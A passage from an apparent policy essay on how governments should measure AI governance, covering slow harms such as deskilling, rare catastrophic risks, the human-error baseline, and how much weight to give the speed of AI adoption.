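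### Slow harms and rare disasters

Some harms never produce an incident, so an incident database would miss them. Walther (2026), in *Is Your AI System Ethical?*, complains that companies measure AI almost entirely by efficiency, cost and revenue, and so don't find out whether it is deskilling the people who use it. The Polish doctors whose results without AI declined had no accident to report. Researchers noticed the decline only by comparing examinations from before and after the clinics adopted AI.

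In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sort AI's harms into six groups: misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. A hacked hospital is easy to count as an incident, but a gradual loss of trust in the news isn't. Bias may be visible only when someone compares many decisions, and even then the result depends on the definition of fairness. Researchers have identified at least 21 such definitions, many of which conflict. To detect slow harms, a government would have to pay for repeated studies with comparison groups over several years. The same studies could measure verified benefit, which is a good reason to fund them despite the expense.

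Rare disasters are even harder to use as a measure. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is about 82%, so a decade without a disaster is very weak evidence that governance is working. Abraham and colleagues call a record with no incidents "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence".

The risk of a catastrophe could outweigh everything else on the scorecard. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work for insurers, warn that in the worst case a catastrophe with direct damage of about $100 billion could cost several trillion dollars in lost output, particularly if insurers suddenly withdrew cover. A 1% yearly chance of losing $3 trillion is an expected loss of $30 billion a year. That is more than four times what X loses to its 720 incidents at $10 million each, and the risk wouldn't appear in the incident rate until the disaster happened.

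Officials can still look for signs of danger. Near misses happen more often than disasters and may have the same causes, which strongly supports GovAI's proposal to report them. Governments can also track dependence on a few suppliers. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models for over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one company's models could affect a large part of the economy at once. They add that the worst incidents seem to be getting more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths by 2025. These signs don't give a reliable probability of disaster, and a government would have to rely partly on expert judgement.

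### The cost of going without AI

A measure that counted only harms from AI would rank a country that banned AI first, because nobody there could be harmed by it. Speed of diffusion has the opposite fault, since it leaves out harms. A fair comparison has to include what happens to people who don't have AI. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) asks what baseline critics have in mind when they list AI's weaknesses, since human advice is often biased or wrong too. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly argue that restricting automated decisions may return the work to people with biases of their own.

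Whether X or Y prevents more harm depends on the human baseline. Suppose AI takes over work in which human mistakes cause 15 serious incidents a year for every million people. X then prevents 3 incidents per million users, or 180 in all, and Y prevents 12 per million, or 480. Y prevents more harm even though fewer people use AI there. But if human mistakes cause 100 incidents per million, X prevents 5,280 and Y only 3,880. The two regimes prevent the same number when the baseline is 30 per million. Where people do a job badly enough, a fairly unsafe AI that spreads quickly can prevent more harm than a safer one that spreads slowly, and a regulator who ignored the human record would hold it back.

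### Where speed belongs on the scorecard

The spread of AI matters under any of these measures, since the total benefit is the number of users multiplied by the benefit to each. Officials also need to know how much people use AI to calculate an incident rate. Adoption figures are therefore worth collecting even if a government doesn't want to maximize adoption.

Speed can count for much more where mistakes cost little. If an incident costs $10,000 instead of $10 million, the benefit needed to justify X's ranking falls from $300 a year to 30 cents, before counting the cost of slow repairs. Almost any useful product would provide that much benefit. Mistakes are likely to cost little in a program that translates menus or suggests titles for photographs, because users notice most of them at once and can stop using the program whenever they like. If people are slow to adopt such a tool, officials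 have good reason to ask whether a rule is the cause.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes that legal obligations should grow with an AI system's impact, its autonomy and the number of people exposed to it. The same factors could determine how much weight to give speed of diffusion. Officials would have to review that weight regularly, because a use can become riskier without any change in the software. For example, a program that drafts doctors' notes is fairly safe while doctors correct the drafts, but becomes much less safe if they start signing the drafts without reading them.
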